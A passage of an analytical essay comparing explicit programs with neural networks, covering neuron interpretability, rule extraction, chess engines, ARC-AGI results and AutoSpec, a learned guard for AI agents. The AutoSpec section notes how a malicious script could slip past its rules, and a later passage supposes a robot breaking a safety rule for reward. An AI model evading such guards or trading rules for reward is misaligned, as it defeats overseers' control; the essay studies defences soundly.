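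The expert systems of the 1980s give the claim some support. According to Mitchell, they often failed in new situations because the experts who wrote the rules relied on common sense without realizing it, and so never wrote it down. This shows that people can state only a little of what they know, but not that no adequate program exists, and a system that learns from data doesn't depend on an expert's introspection. The chess example is also a weaker objection than it seems, because Skalse accepts rules that only work on average, as long as people can understand the rule itself. Such rules become a problem when there are millions of them and they interact.

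### Skalse's dilemma

Skalse answers such doubts by arguing that if no readable program can do a task, nobody can completely explain a network that does it either. The argument is valid, but it concerns whether a program exists, not whether anyone can find it. Skalse concedes that the search may be infeasible even with the help of powerful AI. If no method can find the program, interpreting a network can't find it either, and the dilemma remains. But if the only method that fails is asking a language model to write the program from scratch, interpretation may still succeed, because it starts from a network that already does the task. For the same reason, the claim that writing a program can't be harder than explaining a network is true only if the writers may use the explanation.

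The dilemma is a weak objection to the current work of major laboratories, which no longer treat complete understanding as their main goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team historically aimed to fully understand how networks work, but has shifted over the past year towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported in December 2025.

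### Turning a network into a rule

A 2024 method called MIPS interprets trained neural networks and has found programs that a language model missed. It starts with a recurrent neural network that has already learned an algorithmic task. Such a network reads its input one item at a time and updates an internal memory. MIPS converts the memory into whole numbers, which turns the network into a finite state machine, a list of possible states and the next state for each input. It then searches for a short formula that reproduces the list and writes the result in Python. For a network that tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s, the machine would need only two states, and the formula would be "switch state on every 1".

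MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks and GPT-4 solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not, GPT-4 solved 11 that MIPS did not, and neither solved 19 of them. The comparison is now only of historical interest, since later models write much better code. The 13 tasks still illustrate the gap in the dilemma, because in each case a readable program existed, a language model failed to write it, and researchers extracted it from a trained network. MIPS also failed on 30 tasks that a network of this kind can learn, all of them simpler than what large networks do.

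Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, added a proof that the rule and the network are the same. They trained small networks on facts about families and about graphs, which are sets of points joined by arrows. One network was trained to predict whether a person has a father, and another whether one point can be reached from another in at most six steps.

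The method divides all permitted inputs into cases and calculates bounds on the network's output in each. A positive output means yes. In one network for the father task, the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father on record, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. These bounds hold for families of any size, so the network computes exactly the rule "there is someone who is this person's father". A checker then tries to prove that the extracted rule is equivalent to the intended one.

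Both steps succeeded in 96 of 140 attempts, and at least once for each of the 14 tasks. One network for the six-step task, which could reuse earlier networks for two and four steps, had learned

```
reach6(x,y) if reach4(x,y)
            or, for some z, reach2(x,z) and reach4(z,y)
```

The researchers' own formula combined the two shorter relations in the opposite order, and the checker proved that both formulas always give the same answer.

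The extracted rules also revealed faults that testing had missed. Two networks had to recognise points with exactly one or exactly two outgoing arrows, and neither made any errors on the validation and test data. But their formulas also required at least one point in the graph to be a colour other than red, which was irrelevant to the task. When Hara and Watanabe built graphs in which every point was red, the networks gave wrong answers. This is the same kind of fault as the consistent but wrong rule in the list puzzle.

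The work also supports Wentworth's side. The rule for whether a point is next to a red one was 355,428 characters long before software reduced it to a short sentence of logic. The long version was completely faithful to the network but useless to a human reader. In a separate experiment, a checker with access to only some properties of the correct rule accepted 20 networks after giving them feedback, and 12 were wrong.

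The networks were tiny, with at most 12 hidden units in the main experiment. The checker in that experiment already had the correct rule, so users could have run that rule instead. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Hara and Watanabe did not test whether people understand the formulas. Extracting a formula does not require the correct rule, though, which would matter for a network whose behaviour nobody could specify beforehand.

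### Reading single neurons

Nobody has turned a large language model into a formula. Researchers have instead tried to understand these models part by part. For years, individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret because many appeared to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, but this meant they were studying an approximation of the network.

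Several studies from 2026 suggest this detour may often be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons can involve as few parts as those built from sparse autoencoders. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

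Cammarata also reports that design choices can make a network easier to read. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

These descriptions are labels too, so McDermott's warning applies to them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested theirs by having a second model predict a neuron's behaviour from its description alone. The model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with predicted ones, which repaired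 73% of the repairable damage. Programmers rarely test their variable names this thoroughly. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

Anthropic published similar results in November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention "John", so anyone who trusted it would have missed what the neuron does.

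A person can understand the parts of a system without understanding the whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. In each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
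|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Even if all 286,000 neurons had accurate labels, nobody could read the labels as a rule for choosing the next word. The commenter's point about a trillion parts and a quadrillion also applies here, because a network can be far too large to follow even if most of its parts are readable.

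Readable parts can still help with particular safety tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons that respond to harmful text. These neurons generally detected such text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. In models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, neurons helped show that most of the forgetting methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

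## The case for combining rules with direct prediction

Supporters of combined systems think explicit rules may be worth having even if they cover only part of what a system does, just as an auditor can find a hidden behaviour by reading a few neurons without following the rest of the network. Li and colleagues concluded from their ARC experiments that neither program search nor direct prediction is enough alone. Developers can combine the two in several ways, which differ a good deal in how much people can still read, test and correct.

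### Programs first, predictions second

Li and colleagues' combined system first searches for a program that fits the examples, and uses direct prediction only if it finds none. A predictor always gives an answer, so if it went first, the search would never run.

Program search alone solved 38.00% of the ARC tasks, direct prediction alone solved 43.00%, and the combination solved 56.75%. ARC allows two attempts at each answer, so it takes some care to work out how many of the combination's correct answers came with a program. In the scored runs, program search used its two attempts on the two most common outputs among the programs that fitted the examples. Li and colleagues do not spell out how the combined system shares its attempts. But even if programs always got both, they could not solve more than the 38.00% they solved alone. Direct prediction must therefore account for at least

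`(56.75 − 38.00) / 56.75 = 33%`

of the correct answers, so a third or more of them have no program that anyone could read.

That is a large gap for someone who wants a rule behind every answer. But those who already rely on direct prediction still benefit from adding the search, which raises the score by almost 14 points and may supply programs for up to two-thirds of the correct answers.

The system can also flag which answers come from a program, since it can detect whether the search succeeded. A hospital could use a flagged answer after someone had read the program, and pass every other case to a doctor. This would restore the requirement for a rule, but coverage would fall back to 38% at most. A flagged answer can also still be wrong. Li and colleagues put the rate of consistent but wrong programs at about 9%, and when the system finds one, it never runs the predictor, which might have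 been correct. Running the predictor anyway and investigating disagreements would expose some of these errors.

The share of answers that come with a program also depends on the tasks. A contestant's notebook entry, *Iteration 31. How to improve from 20% to 100%?* (2025), reports that Li and colleagues' program-writing model solved about 20% of the original ARC evaluation tasks and about 1% of those in ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-2, a fallback system built on that model would get almost all its correct answers from direct prediction. These figures are dated, because language models now write far better programs. But a fallback system is still least likely to supply a rule for the hardest tasks, where people may most want to check the answer.

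### Where reading stops in a chess engine

A program can also call a neural network for one of its steps. Modern chess engines do this, and without its refinements their search looks like this:

```
value(position, depth):
    if depth is 0: return network(position)
    return the highest of −value(next position, depth − 1)
           over all legal moves
```

The program tries every legal move, every reply, and so on to a chosen depth. The network scores each final position, and the program works backwards, assuming both players choose their best moves. (The minus sign is there because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.) Someone who asks why the engine moved its knight can get a real answer, perhaps that the position after the best reply scores 0.4 and every other move leads to a lower score. If they ask why that position scores 0.4, they can't trace the reason any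 further, because the number came from the network.

The essay *Limits to Legibility* notes that the Go program AlphaGo could present its search as a sequence of board positions, but not its network's judgement, which the essay calls "the most important part". It adds that the search could pick out a few lines of play that happen to agree with the network. These might convince a reader while giving only a superficial understanding of why the network judged the position as it did.

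The chess engine Stockfish gives some idea of how much strength a program can lose by using a readable evaluation. Experts wrote its original evaluation function using chess concepts. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network trained on millions of evaluated positions, and *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the same search could use either one. The hand-written function was about 250 Elo points weaker, according to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. By the usual Elo formula, the stronger version would take about 81% of the points in a match between the two. The developers deleted the hand-written function in August 2023. Their note on the change, *Remove classical evaluation*, describes it as "probably the best of its class" but no longer important for the engine's strength, although it made up about a quarter of the code.

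This is awkward for supporters of explicit rules, because the developers had a good, readable evaluation and discarded it. But a bad chess move harms nobody, so they had little reason to give up playing strength for readability. Researchers can also recover some of the lost readability. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* applies probing, which tests whether a concept can be read from a network's internal activity, to the network of a superhuman engine.

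A commenter on Skalse's essay suggested making the opaque part smaller. Language models could write 1,000 short functions that each detect one feature of a chess position, such as a pair of bishops or three pawns in front of the king, and feed their results to the evaluation network. A smaller network might then play equally well and leave less to interpret, though the commenter did not know how much smaller it could be. Skalse agreed that competitive systems would probably need some black-box components in at least some fields, and thought these might be acceptable depending on how people used the system.

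*Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* is more pessimistic about such compromises. It argues that pushing a learning system gently towards symbolic programs will barely change it, while pushing hard will cripple it, although it allows that careful tuning might find a useful middle. Stockfish seems to have found one, since its search is explicit and its play is superhuman. But that search relies on chess having exact rules about which moves are legal and who has won, and medicine has no comparable rules.

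The chess program also shows how a combined system can lose the safety advantages of explicit rules, as Leech and colleagues warned. Nobody can read or directly edit what `network(position)` computes, and every choice of move depends on it. The program is still guaranteed to play a legal move, whatever numbers the network returns, because it chooses only among legal moves.

Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, describes a general method based on the same idea. Researchers replace the network with a component that may return anything at all, and then try to prove that the program is safe in every case. If they succeed, the program is also safe with the real network. Suppose a controller runs

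```
if temperature is above 90 degrees: switch the heater off
else: do what the network chooses
```

This program provably switches the heater off above 90 degrees, even if the network is huge or malicious, because the proof doesn't depend on how the network works. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show what the network does at lower temperatures, so a network that never switches the heater on would also pass.

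The way rules and a network are combined matters. Chaudhuri also describes PROPEL, a method that adds a network's output to that of a conventional controller. Its policies coped better with changes in their environment than purely neural ones. But someone who has read the controller knows little about the combined output unless something limits the network's contribution.

A program can sometimes work without a neural network and lose little accuracy. Chaudhuri gives the example of a short program that detects when laboratory mice are sniffing each other with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network. It classifies the mice as sniffing if they are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations are similar. This description leaves out nine learned numbers in the code. The program's input already included measurements of distance and acceleration, so it did not have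 to find the mice in the video.

### Learned rules around an opaque agent

Developers can also leave a network unchanged and put explicit rules around it. This is a common way to protect AI agents, which are language models that use tools to run code, manage files or control robots. A guard checks each action against a list of rules and blocks any action that matches one. Experts usually write the list by hand, and it goes out of date as the agent acquires new tools. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates such rules from records of past sessions that people have marked as safe or unsafe.

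AutoSpec builds its rules from a library of 16 to 24 yes-or-no conditions for each field of use. Each condition is a small function, such as one that checks whether an action deletes files or whether a file is temporary. AutoSpec then repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current rules on the labelled sessions and collects the mistakes. A false alarm suggests that a rule is too broad, and a missed unsafe session suggests that the rules are too narrow.
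2. An inductive logic programming system looks for the smallest combination of conditions that holds in the missed sessions but not in the false alarms.
3. AutoSpec uses those conditions to propose edits. It can add a condition or an exception to a rule, drop a condition, or write an additional rule.
4. It tests each edited set on the labelled sessions and keeps the best one if that improves on the current rules.

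Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a guard that flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that only fetch software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The guard also misses a script that steals login credentials by reaching the network through another program, and AutoSpec adds a rule for it. The result is

```
flag if the action makes a network call and is not a package manager
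flag if the action reads credentials and contacts an outside host
```

A security reviewer could object that a malicious script can escape the first rule by passing for a package manager, and the second by stealing something other than credentials.

The experiments used 291 sessions. In 191, an agent ran Python code, and in the other 100, a simulated robot did household tasks. The table compares AutoSpec with the experts' original rules and with a language model that classified sessions after seeing five safe and five unsafe examples. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that were unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe sessions that the guard flagged, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

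| Field and guard | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 |
| Code: language-model classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 |
| Code: AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Household: expert rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Household: language-model classifier | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| Household: AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

The experts' rules raised 31 false alarms about code, but missed 35 of the 52 unsafe household sessions. When Ma and colleagues replaced the logic-learning step with a simpler ranking of the conditions, F1 on code fell sharply to 0.480, below that of the experts' original rules. The full process took about 20 seconds on a laptop for code and 12 for the household tasks.

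These scores probably overstate AutoSpec's accuracy. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on sessions that the system had not learned from, but the household figures cover all 52 unsafe sessions in the dataset, so none were left to learn from. In a separate and more reliable test, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks and was tested on the other 30%. Its F1 was 0.957 on code and 0.842 on household tasks. On code it raised no false alarms and missed about one unsafe session in twelve. The household score is lower than the classifier's 0.881, although the two scores come from different sets of sessions and the new household test had only about 30 sessions. AutoSpec's advantage in detection therefore looks fairly solid for code but doubtful for household robots.

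Ma and colleagues also asked ten practitioners, each with more than a year's experience of building or deploying machine-learning systems, to rate both methods in four scenarios. The participants saw a session, the correct label and each method's explanation, and gave ratings from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Quality | AutoSpec's rules | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (easy to see why it decided as it did) | 4.97 | 3.45 |
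| Actionability (easy to modify and improve) | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust (confidence in using it in production) | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The widest gap was in actionability. Participants could propose exact changes to a rule, but doubted that they could fix the classifier by rewording its instructions without letting other dangerous actions through. This supports the claim that people find explicit rules easier to correct, but the sample was only ten people. The study also measured their impressions rather than testing whether they could find a faulty rule, and they already knew the right answer for every session.

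With this design, people can read the guard's rules and know which actions it will block, but they learn nothing about why the agent attempted those actions or what it will try next. They also have to trust the conditions, because a rule will still look correct even if the function it uses to recognise temporary files makes mistakes. AutoSpec can only rearrange the conditions it has, so someone must write a new condition before the rules can describe a new danger, though the mistakes AutoSpec fails to fix do indicate where a condition is missing. Rules apply to single actions, so a theft in two harmless-looking steps would not be blocked unless a condition took earlier steps into account. Ma and colleagues recommend using AutoSpec alongside other protections, including human supervision and isolated environments for running code.

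### Rules as specifications for another learner

A guard acts only when an agent is about to do something. Leech and colleagues propose applying such rules earlier, during training, by having people correct a learned rule and then impose it on another learning system.

Suppose the examples of unsafe behaviour show a household robot carrying water past a laptop, and the logic-learning system produces the rule "never carry liquid near a laptop". A reviewer would see that other electronics are also at risk and widen the rule to cover them. A network trained directly on the same examples might make the same mistake, but it would have no written rule for the reviewer to correct. For some logical languages, a computer could also check whether the corrected rule conflicts with other requirements.

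Leech and colleagues suggest that people could then transfer the rule without loss to a learning system that accepts logical expressions, such as certain neural networks that work on graphs. Getting the network to follow the rule is harder, because training usually only penalises violations. Leech and colleagues consider strict constraints impractical for networks with millions of parameters. The robot's network might therefore learn to keep liquids away from electronics most of the time but break the rule when a shortcut earned enough reward. People would have checked the specification but would not know whether the network followed it. To be sure that the robot never broke the rule, they would still need a guard that enforced it while the robot worked.

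## Which tasks each method solves

When a system combines programs with direct prediction, the share of its answers that people can check depends on which tasks a program can solve. The two methods are hard to compare fairly because systems that write rules usually also differ from those that don't in size, training and effort. Li and colleagues removed most of those differences in their 2024 experiment.

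### One model trained two ways

Li and colleagues wrote Python programs by hand for 100 ARC training tasks. Each program had one function that solved the task and another that generated new input grids, with a comment in English describing the idea. Language models then recombined and altered these programs to make 100,000 new puzzles, and running the code gave the correct outputs. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 on these puzzles to write the solving function, and an identical copy on the same puzzles to write the output grid. They then tested both on 400 public ARC tasks.

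The copies solved similar numbers of tasks, but most of the tasks that one solved defeated the other. The score of the combined system gives a rough check on this. In one version of the experiment, programs solved 11.07% of the tasks, direct prediction solved 13.50% and the combination solved 19.50%. Every answer from the combination comes from one of the two copies, so the tasks that both could solve can't have amounted to much more than

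`11.07 + 13.50 − 19.50 = 5.07%`

of the total, which is less than half of what either copy solved.

Two networks can also differ by chance, because training starts from random numbers. Li and colleagues therefore trained many program writers and many direct predictors from different starting points. Networks of the same kind tended to solve the same tasks, but success by one kind did not predict success by the other, so some tasks do suit one method better.

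It is much less clear which method is better overall. When GPT-4 replaced a weaker model in writing the English descriptions for the training puzzles, the program writer's score rose from 11.07% to 18.78%, passing the direct predictor's, which rose only from 13.50% to 15.25%. The direct predictor led again in the largest versions, which trained on up to 400,000 puzzles.

| Largest versions | Tasks solved |
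|---|---|
| Programs | 38.00% |
| Direct prediction alone | 29.125% |
| Direct prediction with reranking | 35.25% |
| Direct prediction with test-time training | 39.25% |
| Direct prediction with both | 43.00% |
| Programs, then direct prediction with both | 56.75% |

In a controlled comparison, the two methods solved different tasks. The comparison of 43% for direct prediction with 38% for programs was not controlled, because the direct predictor trained on 100,000 extra examples and used two additional techniques, test-time training and reranking. Test-time training briefly retrains a network on the examples of the task it is about to answer. Reranking scores each candidate output on several altered versions of the puzzle, such as rotated ones, and prefers outputs that do well on all of them. Without these two techniques, direct prediction trailed programs by nine points.

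### Counting squares and judging shapes

Li and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-format puzzles that each illustrate a single concept, to find out which kinds of task suited each method. Programs did best on concepts such as counting. Direct prediction was better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or vertical, or nearer the top or the bottom.

Counting suits programs because a computer executes them exactly. A loop that counts three blue squares correctly will also count 17. Exactness also helps when a task takes several steps. *Exactness at Inference* argues that rules can be combined only if each one computes precisely what it states, because errors build up when one approximation feeds into another. A program made of four correct functions will solve a four-step puzzle every time, but a network that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others,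 will get all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

Telling horizontal shapes from vertical ones is easy to program for solid bars, because code can compare a shape's width with its height. It is harder for a jagged diagonal line or a bent shape, where the overall width, the longest straight run and the number of filled rows may give different answers and the program has to pick one. The program also has to decide which cells belong to the shape before it can measure anything. A trained network can combine all of these cues without anyone specifying how much each one counts.

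ConceptARC also removes one advantage of programs, which is that they can combine concepts, because each of its puzzles contains only one. Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why direct prediction did so well on them. These explanations of the scores are plausible, but a stronger test would take one puzzle and add steps to it, or make its shapes gradually less regular, and see when each method began to fail.

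Both methods had difficulty with different tasks than people did. Li and colleagues divided the 400 tasks into five levels by how many people had solved them. Their models did better than people at the hardest level and worse at the easiest. Some rules take a few lines of Python but are very hard for a person to spot, while others are obvious to a person but awkward to write as code. So even a short program that a system finds may not seem natural to a reader.

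Li and colleagues were surprised that the methods differed so much. In theory, a large enough network with unlimited training data could learn to predict whatever a program would compute, so the two methods would solve the same tasks. But they doubted that better program search or more training data would help much, and recommended building systems that interweave rules and neural judgement. Scores have since risen much further than they expected.

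### What the contests show

Programs and direct prediction solved fairly similar shares of tasks in 2024. On the same 400 public tasks, a program search that Ryan Greenblatt built on GPT-4o solved 42%. Ekin Akyürek's team solved 47.1% with test-time training, and 61.9% after adding both of Li and colleagues' models. Li and colleagues took this rise as a sign that test-time training does not fully replace program search. But the improved system also used their direct predictor, so programs may account for only part of the rise.

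NVARC, a direct-prediction system, won the 2025 contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a later release that cannot write out a rule, because its vocabulary has only 16 symbols, mainly the ten colours and some markers. For each task, it retrains on 128 altered copies of the examples. It then runs on the new input in 16 orientations and colourings, collects the outputs to which it assigns high probability, and submits the two that score best across new views of the puzzle.

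Systems outside the competition worked differently. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, named 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" after systems that repeatedly improve a candidate solution to one task. According to *Exactness at Inference*, the strongest of these systems evolved Python programs, which makes them inductive even though neural networks proposed the changes.

Case and Danger combined NVARC, the 2025 winner, with AlexNot, their own program search, which uses no neural network. AlexNot alone solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they offer as evidence that the two kinds of system work better together. But NVARC had improved by then. Nguyen and Trinh ran it alone four times and got between 28.47% and 29.86%. They also found that repeated runs of the same NVARC set-up typically vary by about two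 points, so the gain from adding program search may be small.

By the end of 2026, most well-documented, high-scoring systems used programs in some part of their method. The scores below come from hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but not all from the same set.

| System | How it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 | Outputs grids after retraining on each task | 24.03% |
| NVARC with further training (Nguyen and Trinh) | Outputs grids after retraining on each task | 33.06% |
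| Qwen3.8-27B (Nguyen and Trinh) | Reasons in text and gives a grid, then writes a program and checks it on the examples | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Nguyen and Trinh) | Reasons in text with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Frieder) | Several agents write and test programs, then a refiner revises the outputs | 87.22% |

The models also become much more capable further down the table, so these results are not clearly a victory for programs. In the 44.03% system, the program supplied a second answer after the model had already given a grid. Nguyen and Trinh found that these second answers were usually right when the program reproduced the examples. They credit most of the system's improvement to the whole procedure around the model, which also included limits on how long it could reason and a schedule that gave every puzzle one long attempt before any puzzle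 got a second.

The last two rows are the most informative pair because both systems used the same base model, type of computer and twelve-hour limit, and both checked programs, yet their scores are 30 points apart. In Frieder's system, the agents work in separate workspaces so they don't all pursue the same idea, and the refiner inspects their solutions before changing any output. Frieder also trained the model further for one of the submissions. The paper concludes that top scores come from many complementary choices in design and training, so the 30-point difference shouldn't be attributed to the programs alone.

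The contest results don't show whether machines need rules to solve these puzzles either. Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25%, and Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which covers both methods. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports the score but doesn't describe the method. The winning code is open source, so researchers can count how many of the correct answers came directly from a program, how many from a network, and how many from a network that had altered a program's output. Until someone publishes that count, the score is evidence only that machines can solve these puzzles.

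### The same model with and without a program

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2024 experiment. It tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, asking for output grids in one set of runs and for programs in others. The programs used a library of 91 functions for handling grids, and in some runs an automatic search modified the programs. A task counted as solved if the method got every test input right in at least two of three runs.

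| Result | Tasks out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Solved by giving grids | 93 |
| Solved by the best program method | 68 |
| Solved both by grids and by some program method | 65 |
| Solved only by grids | 28 |
| Solved only by programs | 7 |
| Solved by neither | 20 |

Requiring a program therefore lost 25 tasks. Part of the loss came from the library, since Gemini often wrote better programs in ordinary Python. With those programs included, 21 tasks were solved only by grids and 9 only by programs. This count favors programs, because it pools the successes of 14 program set-ups.

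The two methods overlap much more here than in 2024. Of the 100 tasks that grids or programs solved, both solved 65. For the largest models of Li and colleagues, the same calculation as before gives an overlap of at most about 43%. Some of the increase was unavoidable, because methods that solve 93 and 72 of 120 tasks must share at least 45. But programs now solve few tasks that direct prediction can't. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine several rules, which direct prediction did worse than programs in 2024. It has now largely caught up at combining rules, at least on ARC.

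One reason is that the meaning of "direct prediction" has changed slightly. The 2024 network wrote its grid immediately. Gemini reasons at length first, and its reasoning may well include a rule in words, but no computer runs that rule. The 2026 experiment therefore measures what is lost by requiring a rule that a computer can run, which is what supporters of explicit rules usually have in mind.

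The programs rarely failed for lack of a rule that fitted. For 27 of the 28 tasks that only grids solved, at least one program reproduced every example and then got the test wrong. Across all 120 tasks, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found a fitting program for 106, yet no program method solved more than 68. These consistent but wrong rules were far more common than the 9% that Li and colleagues reported. (The two figures count different things, since the 9% is a share of fitting programs and the newer figures are counts of tasks.)

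Perfect selection would have solved only 8 to 11 more tasks. When Gemini wrote 16 programs for each task, at least one program fitted the examples on 102 to 106 tasks, and at least one of the fitting programs also passed the test on 71 or 72. The system picked a correct program on 61 to 64. On about 30 tasks, every program that fitted the examples failed the test.

A model can predict the right grid and still write the wrong program. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that a few examples always fit countless rules, and that people agree on the intended one because they share expectations about what matters in a picture. The model seems to apply similar expectations more reliably when it answers directly. The structure of the tasks may help explain the difference. Of the tasks that only direct prediction solved, 54% had more than one test input, compared with 26% of the tasks that both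 methods solved. A program has to handle all the inputs with a single rule, whereas direct prediction can treat each one separately. The grids were also larger, with a median of 456 cells against 316, which leaves more room for a detail that the examples never showed.

Better models alone may not close this gap. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lead of direct answers grew to more than 30 tasks. But the tasks are public, so either model may have seen their solutions in training, which would probably help it reproduce a grid more than write a program. Frieder's 87.22% on hidden tasks also suggests that programs can do much better when agents test and rewrite them. However, the refiner in that system can change the final grid, so nobody knows what the system would score if every answer had to come directly from a program.

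### Games that answer back

In the games of ARC-AGI-3, a system can try a move and see what happens, whereas in a fixed puzzle it cannot ask for another example. Lehmann and colleagues extend the distinction between induction and direct prediction to these games. An agent that writes a program describing how the game works is using induction, because the program persists and the agent can test it. An agent that goes straight from what it has seen to its next move is doing something close to direct prediction.

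*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early inductive system. Its agent writes a Python model of the game, checks the model against everything observed so far, rewrites it in simpler terms and plans moves with it. Rodionov removed all game-specific knowledge from the instructions and the controlling software, and described the results on 25 public games as preliminary evidence that the approach was promising.

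Two months later, the same approach produced some of the highest scores on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Schema, software that surrounds a language model without changing it. The model first decides what the coloured cells represent, such as a player, a wall or a key. It then writes a program for how each action changes these objects, tests the program on the recorded moves and uses it to plan. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% for efficiency relative to human players, compared with 13.33% for Sol in the standard set-up. With two Claude models, it scored 98.98%. These scores are slightly inflated because Schema replayed any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

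The jump from 13% to 95% may not come from written rules alone, because Schema also gives the model a complete record of its moves and lasting notes, and the standard set-up was short of memory. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history, with no requirement to write a model of the game. Sol then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this newer model scored 62.7% on hidden games by carrying forward notes of its own choosing. Astra's successor scored 100% with reasoning carried from move to move, so a top score no longer depends on software that makes the model write out the rules.

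Many of the best open systems still use code, in different ways. Tufa Labs won a prize halfway through ARC Prize's 2026 contest with a small language model that played by writing and running Python, and later won the contest on the games with 72.56%. Frieder's agents, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. A person could read these files to see what an agent had concluded and ruled out. But the system of Alexis Fox and colleagues, which won the contest's prize for best paper, uses code to search a record of past events. Looking up past events doesn't require a rule for predicting the next one, so a system that uses code may still have no explicit rule to inspect.

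Explicit rules suit games better than fixed puzzles because an agent in a game can gather evidence to tell two rules apart. Lehmann and colleagues list "discriminating probes" among Schema's components, which are moves chosen because rival programs predict different results. Schema also cancels its planned moves as soon as the game departs from the program's prediction. It can therefore detect and repair the fault that made programs fail so many tasks in the experiment with Gemini. This depends on mistakes doing little harm, and a wrong move in a game only reduces efficiency. A medical system could not risk giving patients the wrong drug to find out which of two rules was right.

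### Tasks that may have no short rule

Every ARC puzzle has a hidden rule, so results on ARC can't show how well either method works on tasks without one. Li and colleagues say their method suits problems whose solution can be described in code, such as extracting data from web pages.

Any finite set of answers has some rule, if only a list of all of them. What matters is whether there is a short one, and a common way to measure this is to add up

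`length of the program + length of the corrections it needs`

and compare the total with the length of the answers written out in full. AlexNot works on this principle, looking for programs that compress the data as much as possible, and the rewriting step in Rodionov's agent is a rough version of it. For prime numbers the total is tiny, because a few lines of code need no corrections. A short program that tried to recognise huskies from the colours of individual pixels would be wrong so often that listing its mistakes might take nearly as long as labelling the photographs.

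A preference for short programs also helps a system choose between rules that fit the examples, but it can lead it to the wrong one. In the list puzzle, it favours `x[::-1]` over `sorted(x, reverse=True)`, even if the intended rule was to sort the numbers.

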